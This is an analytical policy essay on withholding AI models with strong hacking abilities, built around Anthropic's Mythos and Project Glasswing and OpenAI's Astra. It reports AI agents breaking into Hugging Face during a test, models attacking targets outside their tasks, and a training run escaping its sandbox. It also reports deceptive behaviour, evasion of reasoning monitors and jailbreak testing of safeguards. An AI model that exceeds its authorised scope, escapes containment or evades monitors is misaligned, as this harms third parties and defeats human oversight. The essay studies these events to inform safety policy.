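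Attackers could also disrupt critical infrastructure. In the larger of the two attacks on power companies that Murray and colleagues modelled, about a million of the company's 7 to 9 million customers lose electricity. That is a serious blackout, but far smaller than the one in *Business Blackout*. Their simulated experts thought that AI could not yet help much with the sophisticated exploits this attack requires. The results from Mythos Preview and Astra have made that opinion out of date, but an attacker who gets in still has to keep the power off. In December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored supply within hours by sending staff to operate the switches by hand. Destroying generators or transformers would cause a much longer outage, but it would require knowledge of the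 equipment, which published tests of AI models have barely covered.

OpenAI's remaining scenario is a multibillion-dollar financial intrusion. Banks can often stop or reverse a suspicious payment, so access to a payments system is worth less to a thief than it seems. In 2016, thieves inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of almost $1 billion but got away with only about $81 million. Cryptocurrency offers less protection, as the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026 showed. An intruder seeking disruption could also do more damage by corrupting records or halting payments than by stealing.

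Astra's demonstrated abilities are most relevant to the self-spreading exploit, because OpenAI's experts watched it find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The other two scenarios depend more on the later steps, for which there is much less evidence. The whole attack could remain unlikely even if a model made several steps easier.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Models have greatly increased the number of known flaws. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

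If the share of flaws that attackers exploited really was 1.4% in both years, the number they exploited at least doubled, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and 1.4% of a total below 50,000 is fewer than 700. If defenders had repaired all the additional flaws before anyone could attack them, the number would have stayed below 700 and the share would have fallen to less than 0.7%. But if AI had made it easy to turn any known flaw into an attack, the share should have risen.

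These counts are weak evidence about damage. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against three companies or thirty thousand. The counts also don't show whether the intruders spread, went unnoticed or shut anything down. The share for 2026 may rise, since attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws. Twice as many exploited flaws also need not mean twice as many attempts, if attackers are short of time rather than flaws. In the illustration above, a doubling of attempts would raise the expected loss from $1 billion to $2 billion.

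The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is better evidence about a single step, breaking in. OpenAI's agents broke into the company while taking a test, though nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI traces the incident to difficult problems in the ExploitGym benchmark. An attack on a company therefore doesn't always require a person who wants to harm it, and an estimate that counts only criminals and hostile states will miss some attempts.

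The breach shows much less about whether agents could cripple a company. OpenAI's system card discusses it as a failure to control the agents and does not quantify the damage to Hugging Face. Agents trying to pass a test have a reason to look for answers or shortcuts, but no obvious reason to stop a company from working or to resist its efforts to recover. They could still stop it from working by accident, for example by overloading or altering a system that customers depend on.

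After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would repeat the behaviour. Using the hardest ExploitGym problems, it planted a second flag in the surrounding test system that a model could reach only by attacking something outside its task. At maximum reasoning effort and without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases. In 43% of a sample of its runs, it also speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. Astra never attacked the planted targets. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services, so the result is limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

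## Does reaching that level justify withholding a model?

The tests make it reasonable to believe that Mythos Preview and Astra can break into well-defended software. Whether a developer should keep such a model from the public is a further question, and the argument for doing so needs several premises:

1. With the model, attackers could do very large harm.
2. The developer could not fully undo a release.
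3. Safeguards might fail to keep attackers from using a released model.
4. Defenders need time to fix the flaws that the model can find.
5. So the developer should wait before releasing it.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because waiting also has drawbacks and helps only if defenders use the time. The premises are also stronger for some kinds of release than for others.

### Three ways to release a model

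| Premise | Open weights | General access through the developer's servers | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could do very large harm | True of anyone with the hardware to run the model | True of attackers who get past the safeguards | True of a dishonest user or an intruder |
| The developer can't undo the release | True | Partly true: it can end access but can't recall exploits | Partly true, with far fewer users to check |
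| Safeguards might fail | Almost certain, since users can remove them | Possible, but the developer can notice and repair the failure | Vetted users often have fewer safeguards, so the vetting must work |
| Defenders need time | True | True to the extent that safeguards fail | This access is how defenders use the time |

The argument for withholding a model is strongest for open-weight models. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Better safeguards would have made little lasting difference, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing such requests.

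A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic released Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, for general sale in June. Within about a week, the US government had applied export controls to it and Anthropic had disabled customers' access, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). But withdrawing a model can't erase an exploit that a customer has already obtained.

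Restricting customers' access to a model does not limit the developer's own use of it. Axios reported that in one Anthropic test, Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it found and compromised a real website with the same name.

### What a month of waiting is worth

Delaying a model's release prevents the damage that attackers would have done through flaws that defenders fix in the meantime, but people go without the model's benefits during the delay. Once a rival releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards, further delay prevents no more damage, because attackers can use the rival's model.

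Suppose, with invented numbers, that immediate release without safeguards would lead to $20 billion of damage, spread evenly over flaws that nobody has fixed. Defenders with restricted access fix 5% of those flaws each month, so a month's wait avoids $1 billion. It also costs $0.4 billion in work that customers can't do and repairs that excluded defenders can't make. The rival arrives after six months. The value of waiting until then is:

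6 × ($20 billion × 0.05 − $0.4 billion) = $3.6 billion

After the sixth month, the developer prevents no further damage, but people keep losing $0.4 billion a month. By the fifteenth month, those losses would have cancelled the whole gain.

| What changes | Damage avoided | Benefits lost | Value of a six-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | +$3.6 billion |
| Defenders fix 1% a month | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | −$1.2 billion |
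| Safeguards would stop 90% of the damage | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| The rival arrives after two months | $2 billion | $2.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Release would do $100 billion of damage | $30 billion | $2.4 billion | +$27.6 billion |
| Release would do $100 billion of damage, and defenders fix 1% a month | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | +$3.6 billion |

With the original costs, waiting is not worthwhile if defenders fix less than 2% of the flaws a month, or if safeguards would stop more than 60% of the damage. If the danger is large enough, waiting can be worthwhile even when repairs are slow, as the last row shows. The amount of harm used as a threshold therefore matters a great deal. California uses $1 billion, while OpenAI uses hundreds of billions.

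The calculation depends on the stock of flaws being fixed. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was unsure whether it is. In his optimistic case, there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" that people can find and fix. In his pessimistic case, each new model reveals kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. Defenders who spent six months repairing what Mythos Preview could find would then have little protection against its successor.

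A flaw should also count as fixed only once users have installed the patch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows kernel flaw. Users who postpone updates would be in much more danger once a comparable model became widely available.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

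Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders can use a head start. About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

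Anthropic reported in its 22 May update that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard for 2 November lists 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real, a figure that includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers will probably never fix. By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects.

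Sources disagree on how many of those flaws maintainers have fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In Anthropic's ledger, a public list of its findings, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By his count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patched flaws, or 12%.

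Anthropic gives two counts of fixed flaws, 629 and 217. Cornelißen (2026) compared them in *Glasswing* and found that the 217 are only the flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger count is therefore the better measure of repairs.

The choice of number also affects the claim in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between early September and November. That figure comes from the ledger, while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 at the time of Garrity's September post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck also took a rise of 1,668 in duplicates as a sign that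 other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic held on to them, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's post gives better evidence for VulnCheck's worry, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Even 12% is low. In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually have before a flaw becomes public, some had probably issued patches that Anthropic had not noticed, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that somebody had patched.

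The point about 90 days has since weakened. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) preserved. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, about 60% would still have been unpatched in November, more than five months later. The true share could be a little lower, because some of the reports may have been duplicates.

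Some reports did not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without having an outside firm check them. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Garrity found that, among findings graded by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The thousands of unpatched reports are therefore less alarming than their number makes them seem.

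None of these counts covers what the partners repaired in their own products. Microsoft or Cisco can find a flaw with Mythos and patch it without telling anyone, as Cornelißen points out. Outsiders can't check that part of the project, which may well be the larger part. In June, Bruce Schneier complained about the secrecy. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

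### Should slow repairs mean a longer wait?

The number of patched open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 97 on 22 May to 629 on 2 November, an increase of about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, which is longer than Anthropic can expect to stay ahead of its rivals.

Giving defenders another month helps only as much as the flaws they fix in that month, so each extra month is less valuable when repairs are slow. A hundred patches a month is about 2% of the reported flaws, the same rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile in the illustration above. The match is a coincidence, since the illustration's costs are invented, but slower repairs make waiting less valuable whatever the costs are.

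Waiting longer could still make sense if repairs were about to speed up, but the dashboard shows little sign of that. Maintainers patched flaws at roughly the same rate in the autumn as in the summer. The constraint is mainly a shortage of people. In October, Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Anthropic then offered maintainers a tool to request scans and sort through the findings themselves, which moves some of the work to volunteers who were already overloaded.

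Companies repair their own code faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, without access to the restricted model. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own software instead of going through volunteers. It did not report how severe the flaws were, so the comparison is rough.

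The Glasswing record is therefore a reason not to rely on delay, at least for software that volunteers maintain. A developer that withholds a model to give defenders time should also pay for people to check reports and write patches. In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in model credits to open-source security, partly for patching. But TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) noted that "Credits are not maintainers". A project with nobody to review patches can't make much use of the credits.

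### Rivals and open-weight models

Critics of withholding a model object that other developers will have the same ability within months, so the developer gives up a great deal for a short delay. Anthropic largely agrees about the timing. In June it wrote that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. In April, Stamos thought open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

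Kimi K3 came sooner than that but was weaker. Moonshot published its weights in late July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). In the government tests, it averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models. It gained full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on 20. But it completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate attack, in one of ten attempts, against three in ten for Mythos Preview in April.

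The length of a head start therefore depends on the ability in question. By August, someone attacking a small, poorly defended company could download a model that sometimes completed the whole attack once inside the network. Someone who needed a new browser exploit could expect much less help from it. AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

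The objection limits how long a wait can be useful, but a short wait still has value. In the illustration, a two-month wait is worth $1.2 billion if the developer releases its model when the rival's model arrives. The head start continues if the rival restricts its model too, because attackers can't use that model either.

Releasing a model can also help rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued that restricting Mythos might slow Chinese companies that rely on distillation. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* judged that distillation from Claude, mostly from Fable 5, was probably part of how Moonshot built Kimi K3, though far from the whole explanation. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reported that some experts doubt the White House's stronger claim that Moonshot built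 Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. If distillation did help much, putting a model on general sale shortens the head start even when its safeguards stop every attacker.

The Semafor column also argues that a ban on open models would be futile and that people should prepare for a world where anyone can download a powerful one. That is a good reason to use a head start for repairs rather than give it up.

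### The unauthorised users

A handful of people in a private online forum got around the restrictions on access to Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The group guessed where the model was, partly from information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data.

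The group reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks without attacking anyone. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group asked for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that Anthropic found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors' systems.

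David Lindner, security chief at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China". That is a guess, and nobody has published evidence for it. His stronger point is that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak over six months would be about 26% with 50 organisations and 70% with 200. A developer that adds partners to speed up repairs therefore also raises the chance that the head start ends early.

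The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. The forum users reached a running copy of the model, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it knew about them. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic could not recall the model, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight one. An intruder could also look for Anthropic's records of unpatched flaws, which are useful to an attacker even without the model. The incident is a reason for stricter controls on vendors, but hardly one for general access, which would have let far more strangers use the model.

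### Defenders without access

The partners in Project Glasswing are mostly large or well connected. Just Security pointed out that schools, hospitals and utilities often can't afford good defences or replace old systems for which no patches exist. It added that European governments had been left asking why a private American company should make decisions that affect their security. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and in June about 200 organisations had them.

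Small organisations benefit indirectly from the partners' access to Mythos. A rural hospital mostly runs software that other people write, so it is safer when Microsoft fixes Windows, as long as the hospital installs the update. With no security staff, it would gain little from using Mythos itself, while a gang trying to attack it could gain a lot. But the indirect benefit doesn't extend to old equipment that nobody patches, or to a small software maker whose product no partner has examined.

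Anthropic's change in August answers more of the objection. Mythos 5 now scans code for business customers who can't use the model directly. They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested patch, but can't ask for an exploit. A dishonest customer could still scan a program that other people use and learn where its flaws are. But the arrangement lets many more defenders benefit from the model without giving every user its full ability.

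### Attackers who already have tools

Another objection is that withholding Mythos keeps little from attackers, because they can already get other capable models. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed attackers used a zero-day exploit developed with AI. Schneier called the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". AISLE's work with small models also supports this objection.

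These facts are mostly about finding flaws, whereas Mythos Preview stood out more for exploiting them. A criminal who already has a weaker model would still gain from one that succeeds at exploiting flaws more often. If the objection were right about both finding and exploiting flaws, it would also weaken the case made by security experts who want a general release, because their case also depends on the model being strong. The best remaining reason to release it would then be its use for other work, such as research and ordinary programming.

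Simon Willison, an independent software developer who did not have access to the model, thought the delay was justified. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he called the risks credible and extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

### Safeguards instead of withholding

A threshold could instead require a developer to show that its safeguards work before general release, rather than wait a fixed period. The public could then use the model for other purposes as soon as the safeguards were ready. Testers could also examine whether the safeguards work, whereas nobody can say when defenders have fixed enough flaws.

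Anthropic has in effect partly withheld Fable 5, since customers get the model without its strongest cyber abilities. When a customer makes a risky request about hacking, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can't complete the most dangerous tasks. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model too. Small defenders outside the vetted group therefore get less capable help with that work.

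The weakness of this approach is that the developer decides when its safeguards are good enough. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been nearly finished by then, but outsiders could not tell from the announcements what had changed since 2 June.

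The greater the possible harm, the more of it the safeguards must prevent. In the illustration, they had to stop 60% of $20 billion in damage before immediate release became better than waiting. If the possible damage were $200 billion, they would have to stop 96%. An average can also mislead, because one method of getting round the safeguards could spread among attackers within hours and give them full use of the model. For a model at OpenAI's Critical level, a developer should therefore have outsiders attack the safeguards before release, and be able to shut off the dangerous functions quickly if someone later breaks through.

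On this view, reaching the threshold justifies withholding general access until the safeguards pass such a test. A longer wait is justified only while defenders are fixing dangerous flaws quickly enough to make the delay worthwhile. The standard for open weights is stricter because no known safeguard reliably withstands a determined user who has the weights. If a model can exploit many hardened systems, its developer should not publish the weights until defenders have fixed most of the flaws it can find or others have made the same ability freely available. This rule binds only developers who accept it. Just Security argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if they cover every model with dangerous abilities, including Chinese open-source ones, and that this will require regulation and negotiation between governments.

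## What have developers done when a model came close to the threshold or reached it?

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their strongest models in 2026, but rarely because a model had crossed a written threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, although its policy did not require this. OpenAI's policy called for a halt at the Critical level, but in September the company generally released a Critical model with extra safeguards.

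### Restricted versions, April to June

Axios reported on 9 April that Anthropic was the first AI company to limit a new model to a chosen group because of the model's hacking skills. At the time, OpenAI was finalising its own cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

OpenAI's approach differed from Anthropic's. It kept its main models on general sale and trained separate versions, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuse fewer requests about security. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme for defenders; Anthropic began with about 50 organisations. By 22 June OpenAI had a more permissive update, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Ordinary customers could therefore use OpenAI's strongest models, but refusals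 and filters restricted their access to the models' full hacking ability.

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale. It justified the release by saying that the model's safeguards were ready, and did not claim that defenders had finished their repairs.

On 9 November Anthropic released two more versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are a single model under two sets of rules. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

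Fable and Mythos have the same underlying abilities and differ only in risk, so a capability threshold can't distinguish between them. A company that wants help with ordinary programming can use Fable immediately, but a security firm that needs working exploits must first convince Anthropic that it is genuine. An attacker can try to get around Fable's safeguards, or can get hold of an approved organisation's access to Mythos, much as the forum users got into Mythos Preview in April.

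### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on the model wherever it did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and let the rest continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

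Some of the delay came instead from a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training, including some of Astra's. OpenAI paused this training to make its research systems more secure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good results. On 18 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, gave no end date for the remaining pauses and said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

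The large run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September it released the model, 27 days after the first announcement. A spokesperson said the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the Hugging Face breach and then because of extra safety work (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

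OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers and gave them first to a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. These included the US government and some companies in OpenAI's programme for defenders, though OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which companies. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its setting for vetted defenders.

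Daybreak Blue lets users do much more with Astra. In OpenAI's tests of red-teaming, in which a security team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. But under Daybreak Blue it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which OpenAI does not want to allow even vetted defenders to make.

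These limits also keep useful tools from defenders outside the programme, who have little time to apply for special access once they are under attack. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that the restricted abilities "can and will help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Hugging Face had already turned to an open Chinese model while responding to the July breach, because Anthropic's models refused to help, Forlini reported.

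### What Astra's safeguards stopped

OpenAI's best-known test of Astra's safeguards concerns misuse by criminals. The test used jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round the model's training against cyber misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison with Sol probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had AI models write the jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score badly. But half the jailbreaks came from an attacking model not used in Astra's training, so Astra could not have done well merely by recognising a familiar style. The sample was also large enough to rule out luck, since Astra's 95% confidence interval is 88.4% to 94.4% and Sol's goes no higher than 64.1%.

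A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, but a model that resists one version of a trick may also resist the next. OpenAI ran a second test with attackers that adapted over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

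Both tests left out the other safeguards that a customer's request has to pass. As Astra writes an answer, activation classifiers check its internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If they find one, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether to block it. Another system sorts conversations by topic and sends those about hacking to a second model, which can also block the answer. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the customer's account. For accounts it considers higher risk, it also has Astra refuse most requests that could help with either attack or defence.

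OpenAI and outside testers tried to get past the full set of safeguards before release. Four private firms, which could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers, who had more information, including the model's written reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added defences against these and continued testing. It wrote that some universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, probably exist for any model of this type.

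The outside tests are better evidence than the refusal rate because they covered the safeguards that attackers would face. They also provide part of what a developer should show before releasing a Critical model, which is that outsiders have tried and failed to break its protections. But OpenAI did not publish how much help its own testers got from the new jailbreaks, so no one outside the company can use the results to estimate what share of serious misuse the safeguards would stop.

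### The risk from Astra itself

The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was more mixed. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. But the AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with a product or component that the real targets will later install. The institute's result is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's tests alone, because a model can behave well in one set of tests and badly in another.

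For this reason, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so Astra may do harm before the monitor stops it. For some requests that software developers send through OpenAI's API, the monitor can only raise an alert.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI tested whether each model could follow instructions about the form or subject of its private reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters while solving a problem. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with this much control could leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI had found no sign that Astra could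 hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which would be more worrying.

Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that finding no failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI has changed its rule for Critical models over time. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required OpenAI to score each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could develop a model further only if the risk after safeguards was High or lower, and could release it only if that risk was Medium or lower. Work to make a model safer could continue at any risk level.

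The 2023 document included a hypothetical case much like Astra's. In it, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards bring the risk down to High. An outside audit then confirms that the safeguards are good enough before training takes the model to the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI did not mention such an audit before it restarted the large run.

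However, Astra might not have counted as Critical under the 2023 version. The first condition in that version required a model to build zero-day exploits "across all software projects", and Astra had failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. The 2025 version requires exploits only in "many" hardened critical systems. The other condition, about planning and carrying out novel attacks, was the same in both versions.

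The rule in force in 2026 comes from OpenAI's 2025 framework, which requires the company to halt "further development" of a Critical model until it has worked out which protections would meet "a Critical standard". The framework also requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently both during development and after release. Its appendices give examples of suitable safeguards for the High level, but its table of thresholds refers to no such appendix for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so before Astra's release.

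Whether OpenAI complied depends on what a halt to "further development" covers. On a strict reading, all work to make Astra more capable should have stopped once the company knew the model was Critical, and resumed only when a Critical standard existed. OpenAI instead examined each piece of work separately and let it continue once it met the new security requirements. The company could reply that those requirements were the standard and were in place before it confirmed the rating. It could add that Astra was only possibly Critical on 7 August, though the framework also calls for extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level.

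That defence is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before the release. Its announcements describe the safeguards it used, including isolation, encryption, monitoring and refusals, but not how effective they had to be. Under the 2025 framework, however, staff are supposed to set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the figure had been 85%.

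The minimum levels may be in OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report, which its Safety Advisory Group and leaders used when approving the release. The system card is a public summary of that report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. An attacker would learn very little from a minimum refusal rate, though OpenAI has good reason to keep the safeguards' inner workings secret.

OpenAI probably complied with a lenient reading of its rule, and it did slow down. But the halt was partial, and OpenAI wrote the standard, tested the safeguards and judged them sufficient itself, even though it wanted to release the model. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and in November it described a new process without replacing the Critical level.

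### Eleven days without frontier training, and a cancelled release

OpenAI's next halt was unrelated to a capability threshold. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to work offline used a misconfiguration in OpenAI's domain-name system to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint reported.

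In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert had that priority, the response was about two hours late. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a central control that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November statement.

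The new monitoring was still much better than what OpenAI had in July, when it learned of the Hugging Face breach a week late. Business Today reported that when OpenAI ran the new monitoring on the recorded activity from July, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

During the 11-day halt, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI's reasons concerned the model's behaviour, and GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, was itself Critical.

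Some critics praised OpenAI's cancellation of Astra 6.1. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gave the company "kudos" and argued that releases were coming too quickly anyway, less than a month after the first Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also gave OpenAI credit but objected to a private company making the choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, because users would not have liked the model.

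In a lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This would provide some of the outside checking envisaged in the 2023 framework, but only after OpenAI had released its first Critical models.

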